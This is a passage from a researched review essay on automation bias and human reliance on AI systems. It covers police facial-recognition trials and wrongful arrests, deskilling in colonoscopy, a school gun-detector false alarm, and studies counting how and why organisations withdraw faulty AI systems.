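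(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27.

A detective who treats the second identification like the first will believe the match has been corroborated when it has hardly been tested. A phone record or a work rota would be a better test, because the software did not use either to choose the suspect.

None of these records show the true error rate. The Post quotes Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project, who points out that nobody has independently tested the technology as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

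Researchers can measure errors during normal work by planting cases with known answers among real ones. The Post mentions a 2012 study of fingerprint examiners that did this. Itiel Dror of University College London and colleagues changed the position of the true match in computer-generated lists of possible matches, then gave the lists to 23 examiners as part of their normal casework. The examiners were more likely to make a false match with a print near the top of the list, sometimes even when the right print was further down. A police force could test face searches in the same way, provided that somebody stopped the planted cases before they led to an arrest.

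### London's live trials

Observers can also watch users directly. Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition, in which software compares the faces of people filmed in the street with a *watchlist* of people the police are looking for. The software alerts an operator to any match, and the operator decides whether nearby officers should stop the person. Computer Weekly reports that researchers attended the last six trials. The University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019) describes their study as the first independently funded academic report on a British force's use of the technology.

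Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, tracked 42 alerts. Operators dismissed 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22 and found that the software had been wrong about 14 and right about eight.

Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports 81 per cent inaccuracy and says that the Metropolitan Police attacked the findings. Eight of the 42 matches, or 19 per cent, were correct, but the other 81 per cent includes 16 people whom operators chose not to stop and four whom officers lost. Nobody checked the identity of those 20. The researchers could confirm that about two-thirds of the people whom officers stopped were the wrong people.

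The same numbers give a rough measure of how well the operators checked alerts. If all 16 dismissed alerts were false, and the four people who got away are left out, operators caught 16 of 30 false alerts, slightly more than half. On the same assumptions, their check raised the share of correct alerts from 21 per cent to 36 per cent. The operators were not simply obeying the machine, but they accepted far too many false alerts for officers to treat an accepted alert as an identification.

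Whether this was over-reliance depends on what the officers did next. Asking somebody for identification is a way of checking the match, and a 36 per cent chance of finding a wanted person might justify a short, polite conversation, but it would not justify an arrest. Fussey and Murray were concerned about a presumption in favour of intervening once the software had flagged somebody, which would put the burden on the operator to find a reason not to.

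Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, draw on the London trials and those of another British force. They argue that what the technology achieves depends on police discretion, but that it also affects how officers use that discretion. An officer who would never have noticed a man in a crowd starts to watch him after an alert, and may then read his ordinary nervousness as suspicious.

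Direct observation shows steps that leave no record, such as an operator's hesitation or an officer setting off before the operator has decided. But 42 alerts is a small sample, and officers who know that academics are watching may be more careful than usual. The software has also changed since 2019, and Essex Police has reported one false match in 383,000 scans with a newer system. The Essex figure is based on all faces scanned and the London figure only on alerts, so comparing them does not show how much the technology has improved. The Essex figure also does not show how officers respond to alerts.

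### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

Some users catch the machine's errors at work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In 2016, the county introduced a tool that uses public records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. A technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so some of the scores it displayed were too high or too low.

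De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores the workers saw and the decisions they made. The workers had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not just ignoring it. Yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when it was high enough that they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

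This is strong evidence that people at work do not always defer to software. The fault also came closer to a natural experiment than anything in the police evidence, because it produced wrong scores in live cases and the correct scores could be worked out afterwards. The experiment was imperfect because the fault did not affect families at random. Families with unusual records may have been more likely both to get a wrong score and to make a worker look more closely.

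The workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history themselves, so a score that left out something important could conflict with what they already knew. This gave them an advantage over the fingerprint examiners and the volunteers in face-matching experiments, who had little information beyond the images the machine had also used.

But the recalculated score is still only the tool's estimate. A worker who overrode a wrong score moved closer to what a properly working tool would have recommended, which may not have been best for the child. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a family if the county had made the opposite decision.

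Careful users can also make a fault harder for the deployer to discover. If workers correct most of the wrong scores without reporting them, then decisions and complaints will look normal, and managers will see no reason to examine the software. A sudden rise in overrides would be an early warning, but only if somebody counts them and asks why they rose. Otherwise the faulty tool stays in use, even though the workers are protecting individual families from its errors.

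### Skill that fades with use

Users can correct a machine only while they can still do the work themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four centres in Poland that introduced an AI for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations. The researchers compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after, when the doctors used it for some patients and not for others.

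| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without the AI had dropped by six percentage points. The margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the drop could be slight or very serious, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

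Lost skill is only one possible explanation. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first three-month period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The study did not include similar hospitals that never adopted the AI, a comparison that would have helped to rule out these explanations. It also counted only what doctors found, since nobody re-examined the patients to check for anything overlooked.

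The Polish doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, after getting used to a screen that marked suspicious areas for them. Three months is a short time for experts to lose an ability built up over thousands of examinations, and Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade concerned operators who had watched a machine for years. The difference matters to a hospital that wants to stop using the AI, because attention might return in days, while a lost skill could take months of practice to rebuild.

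In either case, dependence makes it costlier to switch a system off. Let p₀ be the staff's success rate before the tool arrived, p₁ their rate without it now, and t their rate with it. A hospital that had never adopted the tool would be p₀ − t better off than one that uses it. But a hospital that uses it and stops will at first change its results by

p₁ − t.

On the Polish figures, the first difference is 28.4 − 25.3 = 3.1 points in favour of never having had the AI, and the second is 22.4 − 25.3 = −2.9 points, a loss. Each of these smaller gaps could be due to chance, so they do not prove that this AI made care worse. But they show how a tool can look useful in every comparison a hospital makes today and still leave the hospital worse off than before it bought the tool.

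The loss from stopping also comes before the gain. Suppose the doctors' unaided rate climbed back steadily from 22.4 to 28.4 per cent over a year. In the first six months it would average 23.9 per cent, and they would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients per 1,000 than with the AI. Over the whole year they would roughly break even, and after that they would find adenomas in 31 more patients per 1,000. A manager who has to defend this year's results therefore has a reason to keep the AI, even if they are neither apathetic nor attached to an earlier decision. If the doctors' skill never comes back, the manager is right to keep the AI unless the AI itself gets worse.

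Police forces could become dependent on face search in a different way, by losing their alternative to it. HMICFRS points out that face search has reduced the need for police to share images widely through media appeals. A force that stops making such appeals may lose the staff, press contacts and public habits that made them work. If it later found its face search unfit, it would have to rebuild these while cases waited. Detectives have little face-matching skill to lose, because few were ever good at matching strangers' faces.

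## Case reports of wrongful arrests and false alarms

Unlike most inspections and surveys, lawsuits and news reports sometimes trace a single error from the software's output to its correction. They describe what a detective received and looked up, and what the suspect's lawyer later found. But they start from a known mistake and mostly give the account of the person it harmed, so they can show how the checks missed an error but not how often that happens.

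Over-reliance is fairly easy to establish in these cases, but automation bias is harder to establish because a detective who stopped investigating after a face match might have done the same after an anonymous tip.

### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake card

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a search with Clearview AI, which returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, and they shared the lead with Fargo police. Tom's Hardware reports that a Fargo detective compared Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures with the suspect and concluded from her face, build and hair that she was the culprit. Nobody from the department contacted her before US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July.

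Police had searched with the photograph on a fake card, not with surveillance footage as early reports said. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance pictures. The police chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out that the photograph on a fake card need not show the person who uses it. If the thief had used a stranger's picture, even a perfect search would have led police to the wrong woman. It is unclear whose face was on the card, so the software may not have made an error.

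There was plenty of evidence against the match. Lipps lived about 1,200 miles away, and Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* quotes her lawsuit as saying that no witness from the banks had identified her. According to the lawsuit, she also has a neck tattoo, and the woman in the footage did not have one. An ACLU lawyer told A&E that police had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA. Lipps's lawyer obtained bank records showing that Lipps was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Fargo police first met her on 19 December, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December.

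Reports of how long the Tennessee grandmother spent in custody range from four to six months. She was held from 14 July to 24 December, or 163 days, and says she spent 108 of them in a Tennessee jail. The face match may not account for all of that time. Fargo police told FOX 29 (*Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*) that Tennessee had arrested her for a probation violation, and that they did not know how much of the delay this caused. They also say Tennessee did not tell North Dakota she was ready for transfer until 20 October. Her lawyers told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that they had seen an email sent on the day of her arrest that informed North Dakota officers of it.

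Zibolski at first defended the investigation. A week later he apologised to the public, though not to Lipps, because the case was still open. In their answer to her lawsuit, the city and the detective deny breaking the law or relying on the match alone. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that they also acknowledge they had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training.

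Vagle's law essay *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* uses the case to illustrate automation bias, but wrongly attributes Fargo's admission of errors to West Fargo. The error matters because West Fargo had the same match and charged nobody, saying its detectives lacked the evidence. If the match alone had been enough to override a detective's judgement, West Fargo should have made the same mistake. But West Fargo knew which picture it had searched with, and its policy forbade relying only on a match. Ignorance of the picture's source and weak supervision therefore explain the difference between the two departments fairly well. Prosecutors in Fargo had also reviewed the case and let it proceed.

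Automation bias may still have contributed, because the detective compared the pictures after learning whom the software had picked. Similarly, volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment accepted a weaker resemblance when they saw the label "same person".

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit against the police, gives the most detailed account of what followed, but it presents only one side and no court has yet ruled on it. An officer used a phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office apparently used those photographs for a face search. On 15 December, a sergeant there reported that Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles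 away in Fort Myers, was a "93% match on facial features".

The investigating officer checked the match. He phoned Dillon, who denied everything, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He asked for a search of licence plate readers, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the crime or the days on either side. He also arranged a photo line-up for the restaurant's manager, who said she was 100 per cent sure that Dillon was the man. But she had already told him that the suspect was a regular customer, and Dillon, who was from Fort Myers, was very unlikely to have been one.

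According to the ACLU, the warrant application included the match and the line-up but left out the phone call, the plate search, the remark about a regular customer and the distance to Dillon's home. The suspect seems to have ordered his food in advance. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) points out that this implies an account with contact and payment details, which police apparently never requested.

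The investigation was then inactive for six months. Police arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024, and he left jail on bond the next day. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, after his lawyer showed that he had been at work. That was 59 days after the arrest (69 according to the complaint) and 314 days after the match. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) dates the arrest to 2023, the year of the crime.

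This case fits the definition of automation bias better than Lipps's does, because the officer had contrary evidence and still preferred the match. However, detectives can become attached to a suspect no matter how the suspect was identified. The officer told Dillon that he was convinced after looking at the mugshot and the footage himself, and the manager's certainty would have encouraged him. Distinguishing automation bias from ordinary tunnel vision would require knowing how he treated contrary evidence when a colleague or a caller had supplied the name.

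The police forces' replies show how a wrongful arrest involving several organisations can leave none of them accepting responsibility. Jacksonville Beach police said that prosecutors alone decide whether to proceed with a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff said he would probably kick out of his office anybody who offered a face recognition hit as grounds for arrest, although his own sergeant had supplied the "93% match". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's face search database, said that results are never "matches" and that the officer had been wrong to treat one as grounds for arrest.

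### Jalil Richardson and Trevis Williams

The same sheriff's office arrested Jalil Richardson over the April 2025 sale of a stolen car in Jacksonville. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that face recognition software flagged him as an 85 per cent match. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, after his lawyer produced time cards showing that he had been at work during the sale. Given his 86 days in jail, the arrest must have taken place in February or early March 2026, but Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* dates it to June, when the case became public.

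Reports also differ on the probe image. Reason describes surveillance footage from a car park, while Biometric Update mentions a fake Georgia identity card that the seller had used. If the card carried Richardson's photograph, the software may have recognised him correctly. The software did identify the person pictured in another Jacksonville case, in which a sex offender sent an undercover officer pictures copied from a supermarket manager's Facebook page. The search found the manager, whom police arrested. Police might have avoided that arrest by asking who controlled the account, but not by using better software.

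The sheriff's office said it was incorrect to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was showing a photo line-up to a witness and the witness's brother. Richardson says nobody contacted him to ask whether he had been in Florida. Police apparently had little contrary evidence to override because they had not looked for it. They made a commission error, but poor detective work explains it at least as well as a preference for machines.

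New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a facial recognition match, although he did not fit the victim's description, The New York Times reported that August. A woman in Manhattan had complained that a delivery man exposed himself to her. Police searched with a still from surveillance video, which returned Williams as a candidate, and the woman picked him from a photo line-up. She had described a man about eight inches shorter than Williams, who was also about 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Data from his phone placed him about 12 miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and the case ended in July.

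The New York Police Department replied that it never makes an arrest solely on the basis of face recognition. That was true here, because the woman had also picked Williams from a line-up of faces. But the line-up didn't show his height or weight, the features most likely to clear him. The police may have trusted the software too much, or trusted a sincere but mistaken witness, as police did long before face recognition existed.

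### Why a line-up repeats the software's error

A witness's choice from a line-up is not independent of a face match, since both rest on the same resemblance. In Dillon's case, the ACLU argues that the way police assemble a line-up makes this worse. Florida's database held more than 38.5 million pictures in 2022, so a search may well return an innocent lookalike. An officer then adds *fillers*, pictures of people known to be innocent, chosen because they resemble the lookalike. The fillers therefore resemble the culprit only indirectly, and a witness who remembers the culprit will probably find the lookalike the closest match of the six photographs.

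In a fair line-up of six, a witness who is guessing picks an innocent suspect one time in six. The line-up is fair only if the fillers, the people who are not suspects, look as much like the culprit as the suspect does. A face search can make it unfair by supplying a suspect who looks more like the culprit than any filler. Showing the same pictures to a second witness adds little evidence, since the resemblance that misled the first may well mislead the second.

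A line-up is more useful when the witness does not pick the candidate. In the earlier example, where a witness picks a guilty man 90 per cent of the time and an innocent lookalike 60 per cent, being picked raised a candidate's probability of guilt only from 20 to 27 per cent. If the witness does not pick him, it falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.06.

After a face search, a line-up can provide strong evidence that a suspect is innocent but only weak evidence of guilt. Detroit no longer lets its officers arrest someone based only on a face-search match and a line-up.

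The argument depends on the software and the witness matching faces by the same features. They may not do so when the probe image is blurred, because the software then finds people who resemble the blurred image. A witness who saw the culprit up close remembers details missing from the image, so that witness's choice is stronger evidence. It is uncertain how much stronger, since the McDonald's manager had seen the suspect several times and still picked Dillon.

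In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests that the ACLU knew of, a witness had picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. Witnesses in general may pick lookalikes less often than that, because police will often drop a suspect whom the witness rejects, and those cases don't become wrongful arrests.

### When officers see the suspect in person

Alvi Choudhury, who lives in Southampton, spent most of a day in custody over a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. His solicitor, Gould, says in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that Thames Valley Police requested the arrest because of a match in the national database, and Hampshire police carried it out. Choudhury had no convictions. His picture was in the database because of an earlier wrongful arrest, and it was more than four years old at the time of the burglary.

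The officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he was not the man in the footage. Gould says he had been in custody for almost ten hours when he was released, while the campaign group Big Brother Watch says nine.

If a look at Choudhury was enough to clear him, whoever first compared the two pictures had probably accepted a weak resemblance. Gould believes that they saw two men of Asian appearance and missed the differences between them. Automation bias could explain this, but so could racial stereotyping or the difficulty of comparing strangers' faces in an old photograph and a camera still. Gould also cites official tests in which searches produced false positives for 5.3 per cent of Asian men and no White men. These results suggest that the software was more likely to err in Choudhury's case than in a White man's, but they do not explain why an officer accepted the false match.

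A casino's face recognition system in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man whom the casino had banned. Killinger had a valid driving licence in his own name, but the police officer who met him still believed he was the banned man. According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, the officer suggested that somebody at the state's licensing department might have helped him obtain the licence. A detective later found no evidence of this and could see from video that Killinger and the banned man were different people.

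This may be the clearest evidence of automation bias in any of these cases. The licence was strong evidence against the match, and the officer invented an unlikely story to explain it away. But police do meet people with false papers, and an officer who suspected every document of being forged would behave the same way. The casino's alerts were not reliable enough to justify such confidence. Its security director estimated that about 10 per cent were false positives. A former guard put the share at up to half and said that some of these had similarity scores of 100 per cent.

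Court records also show that the department ordered the detective not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. Without such a report, the department lacks the record it would need to decide whether officers should keep acting on the casino's alerts.

### Custody times and the count of known cases

| Person | Time in custody | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Angela Lipps | 163 days, possibly in part for a probation violation | Bank records from her lawyer |
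| Robert Dillon | One night, then 58 days on bond | Evidence from his lawyer that he was at work |
| Jalil Richardson | 86 days | Time cards from his lawyer |
| Trevis Williams | More than two days | Phone location data |
| Alvi Choudhury | Nine to ten hours | Officers who met him |

In the American cases, the evidence that cleared the suspect already existed when police made the arrest. But the known cases over-represent errors that police could have caught with a phone call, because people who can prove they were far away are the most likely to get their charges dropped and their stories into the news. Somebody who lives near the scene and was at home alone may have no such evidence and may never convince anybody that the match was false.

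The number of known wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States keeps rising. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* notes that the ACLU counted 14 in April 2026. By June it counted at least 15 since 2019. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that Clare Garvie of the Policing Project told Fox News in September that there were at least 16.

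The true total is probably higher, partly because cases can take years to become public. According to the ACLU's dates, the public learned of Trevis Williams's arrest after four months, Christopher Gatlin's after 41 months, and that of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whom Maryland police wrongly sought, after 58 months. More arrests from 2024 and 2025 may still be reported. Some never will be, because the suspect pleads guilty or never learns that software was involved. An ACLU lawyer says some police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

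It can also be hard to decide which cases to count. Kylese Perryman spent five days in detention in Minnesota after police mistook him for a robber. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) reports that the county first blamed face recognition, then said the pictures had not been clear enough for the software and that people had made the identification. The supermarket manager in Jacksonville was wrongfully arrested, but the software had found the right face. Killinger's match came from a casino's system, not a police search.

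The count of 16 wrongful arrests cannot be converted into a rate, because American police publish no national figure for arrests that followed a face search. If there had been 2,000 such arrests, the rate would be 0.8 per cent, and if there had been 200,000, it would be 0.008 per cent. Even a reliable rate would not show how much of the problem is due to automation bias, because detectives also arrest innocent people on the word of informants and witnesses. A fair comparison would need the rate of wrongful arrests in cases that began with a tip of similar quality.

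### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, software that scans school security footage for guns flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had just finished football practice and eaten a packet of crisps. Armed police handcuffed and searched him but found no weapon. The software had misidentified the crumpled crisp packet as a gun.

People had reviewed the alert twice before the police came. Omnilert, the developer, said that its reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it to the school district because it closely resembled a gun. The district's safety staff then reviewed it, found no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police station for support.

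Automation bias could explain the mistake by Omnilert's reviewers, although the packet looked like a gun and they might have made the same mistake without any software. The district's reviewers did not defer to the machine, and the police came because the correction did not reach the principal in time. A principal who knows only that there has been a gun alert has good reason to act on it. If ignoring a real gun is 1,000 times as bad as calling the police over a false alarm, calling them is justified whenever the chance of a gun exceeds about one in 1,000. Once somebody has looked at the picture and seen no gun, the chance may well be lower than that.

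The district did not withdraw or pause the system after the incident. Its superintendent said that the program had done what it was supposed to do by raising an alert for people to check, and Omnilert likewise said that the process had functioned as intended. That defence accounts for the software and the reviewers, but not for why the officers never heard that the alert had been cancelled. The district could have fixed this problem without switching the system off, for example by withholding alerts from principals until its safety staff had confirmed them, though this would have caused a short delay when the gun was real.

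## Counts of AI systems that were withdrawn

Baltimore County kept its gun detector after it mistook a crisp packet for a gun, but other organisations have withdrawn systems that went wrong. Researchers have made three main attempts to collect such cases. The collections are good evidence of how withdrawals come about, but not of how common they are.

### Where the cases come from

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 systems for helping or replacing human decision-makers that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. In 2020 the team asked researchers and campaigners in several countries for examples, and searched news reports and official documents. Only 31 of the systems had gone into regular use. Agencies dropped nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 entries were bans or moratoriums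 adopted in advance, many of them on face recognition.

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, also included systems that critics had failed to stop. They searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted campaigners and academics, and chose 40 systems from different fields with enough public documents to reconstruct what happened. Of these, 24 had ended and 16 were still in use.

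In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies that held 2,109 entries in October 2025. They looked for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped" in the field that records the system owner's response. They found 143 possible withdrawals and kept 91 after reading the details. The owners had deployed 77 of the 91 systems (85 per cent) before withdrawing them.

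The three teams defined withdrawal differently. Redden and colleagues included pauses. Johnson and colleagues counted a product as withdrawn if even one customer had dropped it. Chappidi and Singh left out systems that returned to use or stayed in use elsewhere, such as Uber's self-driving cars, which the company suspended in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running in Pittsburgh.

### From discovery to shutdown

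Johnson and colleagues divide the fall of a system into six phases, which they call discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases can overlap or repeat, and some cases skip one.

The withdrawal of Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, fits this scheme well. The association launched it in February 2022 for people worried about food and their bodies. In May 2023, the broadcaster NPR reported that the association had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and meant to direct people to Tessa instead. The report made critics aware that the chatbot could do harm (discovery). An activist then tried Tessa and received advice that might trigger an eating disorder, such as to count calories (diagnosis). She posted screenshots, which went viral (dissemination). One of the association's vice-presidents accused her of lying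 and later retracted the accusation (dialogue). Two days after her post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down (decision and death).

Tessa ran for 15 months before the NPR story and for about a week after it. In Pittsburgh, the public took 20 months to learn that the city was using software to predict where crimes would occur, and it took another 20 months of campaigning before the city said the pilot had ended. A study that measures only how quickly owners respond to criticism will therefore miss much of the time a faulty system is in use.

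Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them. The cost model predicts this, since unhappy customers can leave and benefit claimants cannot. But stand-alone products such as chatbots are also easier to remove than tools an agency has arranged its work around, and 40 hand-picked cases are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

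Most withdrawals were the owner's choice, but usually made under public pressure, so they are weak evidence that organisations withdraw systems unprompted. Oregon, for example, halted a four-year pilot of a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story. Few owners explained their decision publicly.

Withdrawals forced by a court or a regulator all took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, the lawyers for disabled people whose care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. People mostly sue owners who refuse to stop using a system, so these long delays don't show that lawsuits slow withdrawal. Without the lawsuits, those systems might have lasted even longer.

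### Reasons for stopping, and five projects that continued

Government doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions that Redden and colleagues studied. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Most decisions had more than one cause. The counts for the ten categories of cause add up to 147, an average of 2.4 per system, and readers cannot tell from the totals which cause was decisive.

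Of the 31 systems that had been in use, 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge, and 17 had received critical media coverage. This suggests that agencies seldom switch off a working service without outside pressure. The true share that ended under pressure is probably lower, however, because researchers can find court judgments and news stories more easily than a contract that quietly lapsed, which may leave no public record.

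The reasons given also depend heavily on whom researchers ask. Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 people who design, build or oversee AI systems and compared their answers with the incident database.

| Reason for stopping | Database (91 withdrawals) | Survey (17 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Feedback or resistance from users, staff or the public | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
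| Law or regulation | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Problems with data, design or performance | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
| Priorities and leadership within the organisation | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

The paper's text gives slightly different database counts for some categories. The database covers controversies, so it naturally contains ethical objections, and journalists rarely hear about a project that ran out of money. The survey projects were also at an earlier stage, and only one of the 12 that the organisation had stopped was being deployed.

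The other five projects in the survey column went ahead although the practitioner on each thought the organisation should have stopped it. They were tools for summarising political press material, predicting system bugs, managing security vulnerabilities, extracting details from leases and detecting disease outbreaks. Of the five practitioners, three cited technical problems, three a lack of resources and two feedback from others. None cited ethical or legal concerns. The practitioner on the lease project had warned that the software might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

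These five cases come from people inside the process, whereas most evidence about systems that continue comes from outside critics. The cases fit several theories. A client who insists on AI may be escalating a commitment or making a deliberate trade-off. Most respondents also reported no specific process for deciding whether to proceed, and without one the decision could easily go unmade. But in all five cases the practitioner thought the time to stop was before or during development, so the cases concern the decision to build a system and do not show that anybody kept an unfit one in service. Each case also rests on one person's opinion, and that person's managers may have had good reasons to disagree.

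### What happens to past decisions

Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an owner withdrew a system after deploying it, the owner did not reconsider past decisions. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not look again at résumés that software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen closed child-welfare cases. British exam boards were among the exceptions, replacing the grades that an algorithm had assigned in 2020 with teachers' assessments.

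Reviewing a system's past decisions can matter more than withdrawing it. If a system wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people a year and runs for three years, switching it off protects 1,000 people in the following year, while a review could help 3,000. But the review costs more and identifies people who may be entitled to compensation, so a deployer that wants to limit its losses has a reason to withdraw the system without reviewing its past decisions.

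Compensation was rare too, and it often went only to those who sued. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people after an algorithm severely cut their home care, but paid nothing to hundreds of others it had affected similarly. The state bore the whole cost, although another organisation had developed the algorithm. Such a developer can lose one customer and keep selling the same product to others. PredPol, which sold crime-prediction software, changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its product, and still had contracts with dozens of American cities.

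*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) gives a name to what remains after an AI system is withdrawn and divides it into six kinds, each with a question that an auditor could try to answer.

| Kind of debris | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the institution, even if the system never affected them? |
| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for putting things right? |
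| Capability | Could staff do the task competently without the system? |
| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? |
| Procedural | Do working routines still assume that the system's outputs exist? |
| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from its past decisions? |

The data a withdrawn system leaves behind is the easiest issue to overlook. If a fraud detector marks a family as high-risk and the mark stays in their file, a caseworker may treat it as fact years later, and a replacement system may learn from it, so the family can be harmed even after the detector is gone. People may also have lost skills while using the system, as with the Polish doctors who found fewer growths without their AI after three months of using it.

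Frimpong's evidence is uneven. Amazon dropped an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down women's applications, but no public account describes how three years of its scores affected recruiters afterwards, and Frimpong accepts that any lasting effect is an inference. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is much better documented. A parliamentary inquiry found that the tax authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Johnson and colleagues write that the government paid €30,000 to all the families, but Frimpong, citing government reports from 2021, writes that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress. The two accounts may refer to different dates.

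Frimpong also proposes a shutdown protocol in which the organisation preserves records of past outputs, looks for contaminated data and names an officer responsible for remaining harm. Because an organisation that followed it would be collecting evidence against itself, Frimpong doubts that many would adopt it unless a regulator or a large customer required it and the law gave some protection to those who reported failures honestly.

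### Why the counts give no shutdown rate

In Johnson and colleagues' collection, 24 of 40 systems (60 per cent) had come to an end, compared with 91 of 2,109 (4.3 per cent) in Chappidi and Singh's. Neither percentage measures how often organisations withdraw a faulty system, so the two do not really conflict, even though the first is 14 times the second.

Johnson and colleagues deliberately searched for systems that owners had already withdrawn, as well as for systems under criticism. Let r be the true share of faulty systems that owners withdraw, and let k be how many times likelier a withdrawn system is than a surviving one to enter the collection. The collection should then contain withdrawn and surviving systems in the ratio

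24 / 16 = k × r / (1 − r).

If withdrawn systems and faulty systems still in use are equally likely to be documented (k = 1), the withdrawal rate, r, is 60 per cent. If withdrawals make news and faulty systems still in use mostly go unnoticed, k might be 13.5, and r would be only 10 per cent. If managers drop most bad tools quietly, while long campaigns against those still in use produce plenty of documents, k might be one-sixth, and r would be 90 per cent. Nobody knows k, so the 40 cases are compatible with almost any withdrawal rate.

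The rule for counting products adds to the uncertainty. If 30 police forces buy a product and three drop it, the collection records one withdrawal, even though the other 27 kept it.

The 2,109 entries in the database have a different problem, which is that they are not 2,109 faulty systems. Some describe a person misusing an ordinary tool, some report allegations that may be wrong, and several may concern the same product. Suppose that 60 per cent of the entries involve a system that somebody could sensibly withdraw, that half of those show it to be unfit, and that each unfit system appears twice on average. That leaves

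2,109 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 2 ≈ 316

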